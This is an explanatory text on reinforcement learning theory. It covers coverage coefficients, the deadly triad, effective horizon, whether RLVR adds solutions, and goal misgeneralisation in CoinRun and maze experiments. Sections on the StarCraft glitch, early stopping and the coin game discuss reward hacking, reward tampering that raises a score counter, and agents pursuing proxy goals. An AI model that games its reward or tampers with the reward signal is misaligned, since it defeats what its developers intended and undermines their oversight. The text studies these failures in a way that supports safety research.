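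The distribution mismatch coefficient, D, is the largest ratio, across all states, of the share of discounted time an optimal policy spends in a state to the share of training episodes that start there. If every episode starts at the two doors, D is infinite, because the optimal policy spends 99 per cent of its discounted time behind the right-hand door, where no episode starts. If there is a single room behind that door and the designers start 1 per cent of episodes in it, D is 0.99/0.01 = 99. Training then teaches the policy to act well in the room, which makes going right the better choice at the doors. With ε_approx = 10^−6 and γ = 0.99, the mismatch term adds about 10 points to the bound. If D were 10,000, it would add 100, and the bound would be uninformative.

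The other factor, κ, also measures coverage, but in terms of features, the quantities the policy uses to distinguish one situation from another. It compares how much the features vary along the optimal policy's path with how much they vary in the training data. When the policy depends on a weighted sum of d fixed features, Agarwal and colleagues show that κ can always be kept to at most d by choosing no more than d² state-action pairs as starting points. For 100 features, that means at most 10,000 starting points, even if the world has infinitely many states. Episodes must be able to start from those pairs, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

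Their theorems limit how far the trained policy falls short of any chosen comparison policy, optimal or not. A trained policy may thus match every policy whose situations the training data covers, yet earn far less than a policy whose situations the data doesn't cover. This guarantee is weaker than approximate optimality but often closer to what developers need. It also changes the rebuttal, which now depends on whether training covered the situations that a better policy would get into. States with similar features can stand in for one another in that coverage.

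### When approximation fails

Function approximation can also cause value estimates to get worse with training. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, call one combination that can cause this the deadly triad: function approximation, bootstrapping (updating an estimate using other estimates, as Q-learning does) and training on data from a different policy.

Two states and one parameter w are enough to show the problem. Let the estimated value of the first state be w and that of the second 2w. The first state always leads to the second, and all rewards are zero, so the correct value of w is 0. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, an update in the first state moves w towards 0.99 × 2w, multiplying it by 1.098. If the data contains only this transition, a hundred updates turn w = 1 into about 11,500. A learner that followed its own policy would also update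 in the second state, where the episode ends. That update multiplies w by 0.6, so each pair of updates shrinks w by about a third.

Leemon Baird published an example of this behaviour in 1995. Its usual textbook form has seven states, eight parameters and no rewards, so setting all the parameters to zero gives the correct values. The estimates nevertheless grow without limit, because the learner updates every state equally often while the policy under evaluation would spend its time in only one of them. *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning* (2025) gives a milder example with one state and two actions, in which the number of solutions that Q-learning could settle on changes when the exploration rate crosses a critical value.

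REINFORCE avoids the triad because it learns from complete returns from its own episodes and doesn't bootstrap. DQN, DeepMind's combination of Q-learning with a neural network, has all three ingredients and still works well on many games. The counterexamples therefore disprove a general guarantee without implying that a particular case will fail.

Accurate value estimates can also produce a bad policy, as Baxter and Bartlett point out in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (written around 2000, posted online in 2025). If the estimates are wrong by at most ε in any state, a policy that always takes the action with the best estimate can lose up to 2γε/(1 − γ) in value compared with the optimal policy. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the loss can be as large as 198ε.

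Suppose an agent is in a waiting room where staying gives a reward of 0.02 per step. Leaving leads to a hall and gives a reward of 1 on that step and every later one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true value of both rooms is 100. The agent's estimates are each off by half a point, at 100.5 for the waiting room and 99.5 for the hall. By these estimates, staying is worth 0.02 + 0.99 × 100.5 = 99.515 and leaving is worth 1 + 0.99 × 99.5 = 99.505. The agent therefore stays forever and earns a discounted total of 2 points instead of 100. Each decision to stay loses only 0.98 points, but by the performance difference lemma, the total loss is 100 times the average loss per decision.

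Conversely, an agent that overestimates every value by 1,000 points makes the same choices as one with perfect estimates, since only the ranking of the actions matters. Baxter and Bartlett therefore preferred to adjust the policy directly. In *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, from the same period but posted in 2011, they add that an update based on approximate values can make a policy worse even when the model could represent values that lead to optimal choices.

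### A good representation may not be enough

Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang showed in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) that reinforcement learning can remain hard when optimal values are close to, but not exactly, a weighted sum of known features. In supervised learning, a problem is easy when the answer is exactly a weighted sum of d known features, because d independent examples with correct answers determine the weights.

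Their construction is a tree in which the agent goes left or right at each step and only one of the final positions, or leaves, pays a reward. After 50 steps there are about 10^15 leaves. Random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so with some tens of thousands of features per leaf, a weighted sum of the features can equal 1 at the rewarded leaf and stay between −0.1 and 0.1 at all the others. The representation is good everywhere, but visiting an unrewarded leaf reveals almost nothing about where the reward is. The agent has to try the leaves more or less one by one, so the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with the length of the path.

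In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) studied the case with no approximation error, where the optimal values are exactly a weighted sum of the features. Even with a simulator, the learner may need a number of calls that grows exponentially with the number of features or the number of steps, whichever is smaller. Unlike in supervised learning, the learner isn't given the correct answers. The optimal value of a state is the reward the learner would get by acting optimally from there on, and it can't observe that until it knows how to act optimally.

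Stronger assumptions restore the guarantee. In the analysis by Agarwal and colleagues, if the values of *all* policies are weighted sums of the features, the approximation error vanishes and a modest amount of data is enough, provided that κ is bounded. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) concerns the intermediate case, where the assumption holds for every policy in a chosen set. Chen and colleagues describe efficient exploration with simple function approximation, especially linear, as a major research direction in its own right.

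### The effective horizon

Worst cases don't show how hard typical problems are, so Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan measured what makes problems hard for the algorithms people use. They took 155 deterministic worlds from common benchmarks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen, a set of generated video games, and 33 grid worlds. A program listed every state of each world, up to tens of millions, so they knew the exact optimum. To keep this feasible, they limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps.

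The analysis began with the surprising finding that, in 104 of the 155 worlds, an agent can act optimally by always taking the action that would be worth most if it chose every later action uniformly at random. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 77 per cent of these worlds, but in only 29 per cent of the others.

The delivery robot's corridor has this property. If the robot moves at random after its first step, going right from cell 2 is worth 4.1 points and going left is worth 2, so random behaviour is enough to identify the best move. The property disappears if the reward for the shelf rises from 2 to 6. Going right is then worth 8.1 under good behaviour but only 5.4 under random behaviour, because the robot so often wanders back to the shelf. Looking one step further ahead solves the problem. If the robot also picks the better action in cell 3 and moves at random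 only after that, going right from cell 2 is worth 6.3, which is more than the 6 points for the shelf.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy or GORP. At each step, it tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, completes each sequence with m random continuations, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average. With A actions and T steps per episode, this takes T² · A^k · m steps of experience, which one can also write as T² · A^H with

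H = k + log_A(m)

The effective horizon is the smallest value of H over all choices of k. It is low when a short search followed by random play is enough to tell good actions from bad. If every good action earns a reward, the effective horizon hardly depends on the length of the episode, whether the rewards arrive immediately or all at the end. If only one sequence of actions earns any reward, it is about as large as T. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, it is at most 10.2. By the worst-case formula, learning this game could take more than 10^25 steps of experience, but PPO and DQN each solved it in under 1.5 million.

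The study then compared several formulas with the results of PPO and DQN. The rank correlation in the table measures how well a formula ranks the solved worlds by how much experience the algorithm needed. The percentages show how often the formula correctly predicted whether the algorithm would find an optimal policy, using a cut-off chosen to fit the results.

| Formula based on | PPO: rank correlation | PPO: correct predictions | DQN: rank correlation | DQN: correct predictions |
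|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and full horizon (worst case) | 0.24 | 63% | 0.15 | 76% |
| States × actions × horizon | 0.26 | 67% | 0.31 | 77% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 86% | 0.74 | 86% |

Always predicting success would have been right in 61 per cent of the worlds for PPO and 75 per cent for DQN, so the formula that uses the number of states adds very little. The effective horizon predicts how much training PPO needs about as well as DQN's results do, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.77 respectively. This is direct evidence that the number of states is a poor measure of difficulty, at least for worlds with up to tens of millions of states.

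GORP does not need to generalise, because in a deterministic world it can memorise a single sequence of actions. A follow-up paper, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), added chance by making the previous action repeat with a probability of 25 per cent at each step. Its algorithm, SQIRL, plays at random and trains a neural network to predict the returns that follow, then applies a few rounds of the Bellman equation and chooses the actions with the highest predicted returns. The bound on the experience SQIRL needs is exponential only in the effective horizon, and it depends on the complexity of the functions the network can represent rather than on the number of states.

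SQIRL solved 69 of the 155 modified worlds, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN and 26 for GORP. It never succeeded where both PPO and DQN had failed, and the amounts of experience SQIRL and PPO needed had a rank correlation of 0.83. The researchers tuned SQIRL separately for each world, which inflates its results, and they present it as a tool for explaining other algorithms, not as a replacement for them.

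### Which assumptions trained networks meet

SQIRL's main assumption about the network is that it predicts well on new examples from its training distribution. This is the best-supported assumption in this area. Experiments in supervised learning have confirmed it many times, and SQIRL could hardly have solved so many environments if its networks could not do this. The assumption does not cover situations unlike those in training.

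There is much less evidence about the coverage factors D and κ. Calculating D requires knowing which states an optimal policy would visit, and nobody knows this for Go or for conversation. A neural network's features change during training, so κ has to stay bounded at every update. Agarwal and colleagues remark that modern methods often transfer to a different distribution much better than worst-case theory suggests, but this is a general observation about machine learning, not a measurement of ε_approx or D for any trained policy. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues point out that even the broadest theories of strategic exploration require the environment to have a good deal of linear structure, which Go and language are not known to have.

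Most of the 155 benchmark environments have a low effective horizon. The evidence for full-length Atari games is indirect, because nobody can list all their states. In those games, GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two of seven and one of them in three others.

A related theorem for language models shows how much the starting point of exploration matters. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) treats a mathematical problem as a tree of possible texts, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The value of a token under the random policy is then the probability that a random continuation ends in a correct answer. This value is positive exactly when a correct answer can still be reached. Always choosing the token with the highest value therefore leads to a correct answer, and so is optimal, for every solvable problem of this form.

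Those values can be infeasible to estimate, however. If only one text of 35 tokens is correct and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a uniformly random text of that length is correct with probability 10^−175. No feasible number of samples would contain a success, and the effective horizon is about as long as the text. Reinforcement learning on such problems can work only because it starts from a model that already gives correct answers a far higher probability.

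## Which behaviour training can find

A policy trained with REINFORCE or PPO can stay far below the maximum return in familiar situations, however long training lasts, as with the robot that always turned left. If the policy never tries an action, it never receives a return for that action, so no update can reinforce the action. The action's probability can change only as a side effect of updates to other actions or in other situations.

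### A glitch worth a million points

In an online discussion of Turner's ideas in late 2022, one commenter wrote that agents "definitely behave as reward maximizers" on the training points they have seen, because that is what training selects for. Christiano had made a similar claim. Turner replied that reinforcement learning constantly produces agents that don't maximise reward in training. For example, agents die in video games, and AlphaZero presumably doesn't play perfect chess. He added that if 300 precise actions in a row would set off a glitch worth a million points of reward in StarCraft, training DeepMind's AlphaStar would not find it in any realistic amount of time.

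The first two examples are failures of skill, and more training or a larger network may reduce them. Turner expected the reply that early game-playing agents were weak, and asked why anyone should assume that a far more capable system would reach the maximum instead of a decent score. The glitch is a harder problem, because more of the same training may not help.

Suppose that each of the 300 steps offers ten actions and only one is right. The chance of completing the sequence depends on how likely the policy already is to take each right action:

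| Probability of each right action | Chance per attempt | Attempts needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (all ten equally likely) | 10^−300 | 10^300 |
| 0.9 | 2 × 10^−14 | 5 × 10^13 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 20 |

At 0.9 per step, an agent that played 29 million games, as AlphaGo Zero did, would have about 1 chance in 2 million of setting off the glitch even once. At 0.99, it would set off the glitch within an afternoon. The game has the same states and rewards in every row, so the number of states can't explain the difference. The rows differ in coverage, which is the probability that the policy gathering the data gives to the behaviour.

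At 0.9 per step, the glitch adds about 0.00000002 points to the policy's expected return. The exact gradient of the expected return would still point slightly towards the glitch. But training estimates the gradient from samples, which don't include the million points until an attempt succeeds.

A single success may not be enough either. If each right action has a probability of 0.1, PPO's usual clipping limit stops pushing that probability up at about 0.12 in one round of updates. The chance of completing the whole 300-action sequence grows by a factor of 1.2^300, or about 6 × 10^23, but is still only 6 × 10^−277. An agent that took each right action with probability 0.99 would soon succeed again, and its updates would accumulate.

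Turner also suspected that an agent might settle into its existing strategies so quickly that it would never find the glitch, even in unlimited time, though he noted that he hadn't checked the mathematics. The argument works if the chance of finding the glitch falls fast enough from one attempt to the next. The probability of ever succeeding is at most the sum of the chances on all attempts. If the first chance is 2 × 10^−14 and each one after that is 0.1 per cent smaller than the one before, the sum over infinitely many attempts is 2 × 10^−11. If the chances instead shrink in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the sum grows without limit, and an agent whose attempts are independent would eventually succeed, but it would take too long to matter in practice.

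Lawrence Chan, the AI safety researcher whose essay had started the discussion, argued that selecting agents hard enough for some property should produce agents that care about something like it. Turner compared this to the reasoning of a gunsmith who knows about natural selection but not biology, and who predicts that wolves will evolve rifles because wolves with rifles would be much fitter. The gunsmith is right about the advantage, but no series of mutations leads to it. Turner accepted that this problem doesn't arise if the agents under selection already vary in a trait. Some mechanism must then produce the trait, and selection can act on it even if nobody knows what the mechanism is.

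In policy-gradient training, the variation comes from differences between sampled episodes. This supports only a weaker version of the commenter's claim, that training favours the behaviours that earn more reward among those the policy tries.

### Where a training run comes to rest

Training itself reduces this variation, because as rewarded actions become more likely, the policy samples other actions less often. Researchers measure the remaining variation by entropy, −Σ p · log p, where p is the probability of each action. Entropy is zero when the policy always takes the same action.

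Low entropy also slows the correction of mistakes. Suppose the delivery robot chooses between right and left in cell 2 and moves right with probability p. The average REINFORCE update towards the better action is proportional to p · (1 − p) times the difference in return. At p = 0.5, the factor p · (1 − p) is 0.25. If the robot has come to move left 99.9 per cent of the time, the factor is about 0.001. The robot then learns that right is better about 250 times more slowly, and it tries moving right on only one visit in a thousand.

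Developers can counteract this by adding an entropy bonus, a constant τ times the entropy, to the quantity that training maximises. For a single choice, the best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to e^(return/τ). With τ = 2 and returns of 8.1 and 2, the robot should go right about 95 per cent of the time and average 7.8 points. The robot keeps exploring, but even perfect training would now leave it below the maximum reward.

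For language models, developers often penalise distance from the starting model instead. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, analyse training with the objective

J_β(π) = J(π) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses that the trained policy gives. If nothing restricts the form of the policy, the optimum is

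π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

for a response y to a prompt x with reward r. Training thus multiplies the starting probabilities by factors that depend on reward. Suppose a right answer earns 1, everything else earns 0, and β is 0.1. The weight of the right answer rises by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, relative to the rest. If the starting model gives the right answer 1 per cent of the time, the optimal policy gives it 99.6 per cent of the time. If the starting model gives it once in a million attempts, the optimal policy gives it in only 2 per cent. Halving β would raise this to 99.8 per cent.

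A developer can also stop the run early. Byrnes pointed out in the same discussion that programmers don't want reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way they did not intend, so they will choose architectures and training settings that avoid it by keeping training from finding the global optimum. Chan replied that a developer who stops training must be using some criterion, probably a second measure of success. He thought this still selects for the sum of the original reward and the second measure, and noted that an explicit penalty can be treated as a change to the reward. He also doubted that developers would keep a second measure out of training, since training directly on what they care about usually works better.

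Turner disagreed about the stopping rule. The second measure produces no gradients, so it doesn't reinforce any particular action. It also selects only weakly among policies. Choosing the best of 12 training runs supplies log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of information, whereas picking one policy from the class of 2^1,000,000 considered earlier takes a million bits.

Turner is right about a single project, because a stopping rule can only choose among policies that the gradient updates have already produced. A penalty on distance from the starting model affects every update, so Chan's comparison fits penalties better than stopping rules. Selection by developers could still accumulate across models if they reuse the settings that passed their tests, though ten rounds of choosing among 12 runs would supply only 36 bits. Another participant proposed testing the dispute by training two reward models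 on separate samples of the same human preferences, then using one to train an agent and the other to decide when to stop training.

### What the starting model has to cover

Chan expected existing techniques, such as pretraining on large amounts of text, imitating humans, and giving extra rewards for novelty, to fix many exploration problems. Pretraining makes the largest difference for language models, and Foster and colleagues studied how much of a head start it must give.

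They define the coverage coefficient C as the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, of a response's probability under the optimal penalised policy to its probability under the starting model. If the optimal policy almost always gives an answer that the starting model gives once in a million attempts, C is about a million. It would also take roughly that many draws from the starting model to get that answer.

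The analysis counts the responses the learner generates separately from those whose reward it checks, since checking can require a human expert or a long computation. Online DPO, which repeatedly samples pairs of responses from the current model and trains on their rewards, can need about C or e^(R/β) checks, whichever is smaller, where R is the largest possible difference in reward. A variant called XPO adds a bonus for exploration. The number of checks it needs grows with the square of the number of features that describe a response, but doesn't depend on C. However, nobody knows how to carry out its updates efficiently in general.

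Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the cost of generating responses in every case. With rewards scaled to a range of 1 and d features, a learner must either check at least an eighth of all possible responses or generate a number of the order of

min{e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C}

With β = 0.01 and a million features, the first two terms are about 5 × 10^21. If C is 10^12, the learner therefore has to generate about a trillion responses. The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden response that earns a high reward. The learner must either search through parameter settings until one makes the hidden response likely, which takes exponentially long in the number of features, or keep sampling from the starting model until the response appears by chance.

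Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this limit. It first draws many pairs of responses from the starting model, and checks the rewards of a pair only if their features differ in a way that earlier pairs have not covered. It then fits a model of the reward and draws further responses from the starting model, keeping those with high predicted reward more often. As C grows, the algorithm must generate more responses but doesn't need more reward checks, so extra computation can replace expensive feedback, though the algorithm still depends on the starting model's coverage.

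The bound applies to a simplified policy, equivalent to a language model in which only the last layer learns, and to learners that discover responses only by sampling. A developer who supplies worked examples or starts the model halfway through a solution gives it information that the theorem doesn't account for. Exploring token by token can also help. If the optimal policy always writes a certain 35-token answer and the starting model gives each right token a probability of 0.5, the ratio for the whole answer is 2^35, or about 3 × 10^10, but the ratio for each token is only 2. Foster and colleagues show that the token-level ratio can determine how much sampling the learner needs if the optimal policy has a suitably simple form at each token. Without such structure, the learner gets no signal that a correct first token was correct, just as it gets none after the first right action in the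 StarCraft glitch.

### Does reinforcement learning add solutions?

A sampled model can in principle produce any text, including any solution. Training may only make solutions more frequent that the starting model already finds in a reasonable number of attempts, or it may also let the model find others in a similar number of attempts. The experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

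The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model, the pretrained model before reinforcement learning, solves one problem in 10 per cent of attempts and another in 2 per cent, and training changes these rates to 90 per cent and 0.01 per cent. Pass@1 rises from 6 to 45 per cent, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to about 51 per cent. The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but the base model is better if someone can pick out the right answer from hundreds.

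Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. They compared Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR, though the starting models for programming and images had already had some further training. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts at each problem.

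The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had missed. On the 30 problems of AIME24, a mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

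In a further experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 2,000 mathematics problems and kept 821 similar ones for testing. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples several responses to the same problem, here eight, and compares each reward with the group's average. The percentages of problems solved were:

| Model | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
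|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Since the reward is 1 for a correct answer, the first column also shows the average reward on the training problems. The base model found correct answers to 67.2 per cent of them within 256 attempts, so a policy that always gave those answers would earn at least 0.672 on average. After 450 steps of 128 problems each, or almost 29 passes through the set, the trained model earned 0.425, well short of the maximum even on familiar problems. The reward was still rising, so longer training would have narrowed the gap. But a developer who wanted the model to solve many different new problems would have stopped at step 150, when the average reward was 0.261.

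GRPO's group comparison explains part of the shortfall. If all eight responses to a problem fail, their rewards all equal the group's average, and the problem contributes nothing to that update. With a success rate of 0.1 per cent, a group of eight contains a success 0.8 per cent of the time. Over the roughly 230 responses per problem in the whole run, the chance of at least one success is about 21 per cent, unless progress on other problems raises the rate.

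Several attempts to preserve variety did not close the gap at high k. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, making its choices more random, until its entropy matched the base model's, but the trained model still solved fewer problems. Sampling 32 responses per problem instead of eight helped slightly. A weak penalty on distance from the starting model, with β = 0.001, left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, improved results at every k they tested. The stronger model's solutions don't depend on what the smaller model would have sampled on its own.

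Lucky guesses make the mathematics results harder to interpret. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem would have a 64 per cent chance of including the right answer. Yue and colleagues removed the problems that looked guessable and found a similar pattern in the remaining 18. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems. In one set of 25 problems that the base model rarely solved, taken from an easier benchmark, 24 had at least one sound solution. Guessing is also much less plausible for the programming problems, because an answer has to pass a series of tests. But the crossover does not appear on every benchmark. On MATH500, the model trained for 150 steps solved 97.2 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 96.2 per cent for the base model.

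*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) later disputed what a falling curve implies. It followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others that it had solved went unsolved, and the losses increasingly outweighed the gains. Restricting updates to problems in the lowest-success group, labelled 0 correct out of 8, raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Chance alone can produce some of the gains and losses on individual problems. A problem with a 0.1 per cent success rate has a 77 per cent chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and the unchanged model would then have a 23 per cent chance of solving it in another 256. The improvement from restricted updates is therefore stronger evidence than the gains and losses on individual problems.

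Training can also find new solutions by making the model more reliable at each step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models learn solvable sub-tasks and combine them into chains of reasoning that the base model did not produce. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the base model gets each right 30 per cent of the time. The probability of getting all 20 right is about 3 × 10^−11, so sampling would not find the solution. If training on easier problems rewards the same steps separately and raises the success rate of each to 95 per cent, the probability of the whole solution rises to 36 per cent. A StarCraft agent could find the 300-action glitch in the same way if something else in the game rewarded each part of the sequence.

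*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) is closer to Yue and colleagues' position, arguing that without search or another outside source of solutions, RLVR mainly changes the probabilities of outputs the model already samples. It also explains that a uniform entropy bonus is a poor remedy because easy problems benefit from less variety, while problems at the edge of the model's ability need to keep it. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) treats the crossover as a shift of success from some prompts to others and rejects the idea that the base model sets an absolute ceiling. It cites work in which rewards for intermediate progress recovered rare behaviours that a reward for the final answer alone had missed. A small test in *What Broke & Why* (2026) supports the more pessimistic reading, that RL "sharpens" but "does not expand". Pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points and pass@64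 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, but losing one problem out of 30 would produce a fall of that size.

The results are compatible if coverage is a matter of degree. Each training step in Yue and colleagues' experiment samples eight responses to each of 128 problems, or 1,024 responses, so 450 steps sample about 460,000. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000 on every problem appears about once per step. One with a probability of 1 in 10 million has less than a 5 per cent chance of appearing in the whole run, unless training on something else first makes it more likely.

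The same arithmetic applies to unintended ways of earning reward. A StarCraft agent that starts from random play has almost no chance of finding a glitch that takes 300 steps to trigger. A language model whose pretraining text included a guide to the glitch might take each correct step with probability 0.99, in which case it would find the glitch in about twenty attempts on average.

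## How a network acts in new situations

Even if a network has learned the best behaviour in every situation that training covers, many policies share that behaviour and act differently in other situations. How the network acts in new situations depends on which of these policies it has learned.

### Several goals with the same reward

In a simple video game, a character starts at the left end of each level and a coin lies at the right end. Touching the coin ends the level and adds 10 points to a counter, which the training algorithm reads as the reward. A policy can play these levels perfectly by heading for the coin, by heading for the right-hand end, or by doing whatever makes the counter rise. Suppose testers then build two new kinds of level. One has the coin on a ledge halfway along, where a character running right would miss it. The other has a switch next to the start that adds 20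 points and ends the level. The policies earn these rewards:

| Level | Heads for the coin | Heads right | Makes the counter rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Coin on a ledge | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Switch next to the start | 10 | 10 | 20 |

All three policies take the same actions on the training levels, so adding more levels of that kind would never distinguish them. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several hypotheses equally well. If the game has 100 states that training never reached, with two actions in each, then 2^100 policies, or about 10^30, behave identically in training.

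*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats reward tampering, as in the last row, as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. It is misgeneralisation relative to what the designers wanted, but the tampering policy scores higher on the training reward than the others.

All these policies fit the training data, so the choice between them depends on inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some policies over others that fit its data equally well. For example, a policy with two weights might move right with probability 1/(1 + e^−z), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The input x₁ is s when the coin is to the right and −s when it is to the left, so s measures how strongly the inputs signal the coin's position. The input x₂ is always 1. Because the coin is always to the right in training, every update changes w₁ and w₂ in the ratio s to 1. Suppose both weights start at zero and training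 stops at z = 5, where the policy moves right 99.3 per cent of the time.

| s | w₁ | w₂ | z in training | z with the coin on the left | Behaviour with the coin on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | Moves away from the coin 95% of the time |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | −3 | Moves towards the coin 95% of the time |

The two policies have the same training data and rewards, and they behave the same way in training. They go opposite ways in the new level because one receives a stronger signal of where the coin is.

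Many policies can fit the same training, but they are not all equally likely to result from it. In one online discussion, Turner objected to a model in which a network ends up with a goal picked at random from those that fit its training. He cited a network that he and his collaborators had studied, which had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. Most of the goals that fit this training have nothing to do with cheese or corners in other mazes. Turner had predicted that the network would tend to go to the top right and look for cheese there, and he reported that it did. He based his prediction on which features had regularly accompanied reward, and it was much more specific than any prediction based on a random choice of goal.

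### Coins, corners and keys

Researchers have tested underdetermination with CoinRun, a game much like the one above but with enemies and obstacles. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, reports that with enough training levels and time, the algorithms learn a near-optimal policy for all its levels. A program generates the levels, so most are new to the network, but the coin is always at the far right.

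Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train agents on levels where the coin was always at the end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which an agent gets stuck or dies. The distinction matters in practice because improving an agent's capabilities may not correct its goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that if an agent plans towards the wrong goal, predicting the effects of its actions better can make matters worse, because it then reaches that goal more reliably.

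An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected 59.13 per cent of the moved coins, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. Better skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference, and the trained agent kept running past coins it had missed. If average reward had been the only measure, the agent would have seemed to have partly learned to pursue the coin.

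To distinguish the two kinds of failure more formally, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if it were following an arbitrary fixed policy. They tested this in a small grid world. By this measure, a policy that walked to the goal's old location was more than 99.9 per cent likely to be goal-directed. A policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed was about 7 per cent likely to be. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

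When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it wherever it was, and randomising more levels helped further. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it about 55 per cent of the time in those levels, it loses only about 0.9 per cent of the total available reward, yet PPO still found and reinforced the better behaviour. A separate replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level, and the agent then coped with coins placed anywhere.

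An agent trained in mazes with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even after the cheese had moved. Langosco and colleagues then varied the training mazes by scattering the cheese over a growing region around the corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though location had become a useful but imperfect clue to the reward.

The proxy can also be a step towards the reward. In one game, agents earn reward only by opening chests, and each chest needs a key. Agents trained with twice as many chests as keys did well by collecting every key. When given twice as many keys as chests, they often collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless and collecting them reduced the agents' discounted return. Keys appeared more often than rewards and always came before them, which may have made "collect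 keys" easier to learn.

The CoinRun agents also had a critic, a network that explicitly estimates future reward and supplies PPO's baseline. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images and found that it gave high values near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. It had learned to use the end of the level to predict reward, which had worked perfectly in training. The policy did not follow the critic's estimates. In levels where the character could walk through the end wall, the critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall, but the policy moved the character through it in all 114 cases.

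### When training produces the intended goal

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a condition under which a proxy can survive training. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy as well as possible and still fall short on the true goal by more than some amount C. Assume that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that on all other levels, pursuing the proxy as well as possible also achieves the maximum true return. If distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, then some policy that pursues the proxy everywhere falls at most α short of the maximum average return, because it loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the rest.

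With α = 0.01, such a policy's training return falls short of the best possible by at most 1 per cent of the return scale. If 90 per cent of the levels it meets after training are distinguishing, with C = 0.5, then by the theorem its average return there can be more than 0.45 below the maximum. A policy can therefore earn a near-maximal return in training and still have a very large loss elsewhere. However, the theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out inductive bias. The CoinRun agents show that training can produce the intended goal even when pursuing the proxy would reduce training return very little.

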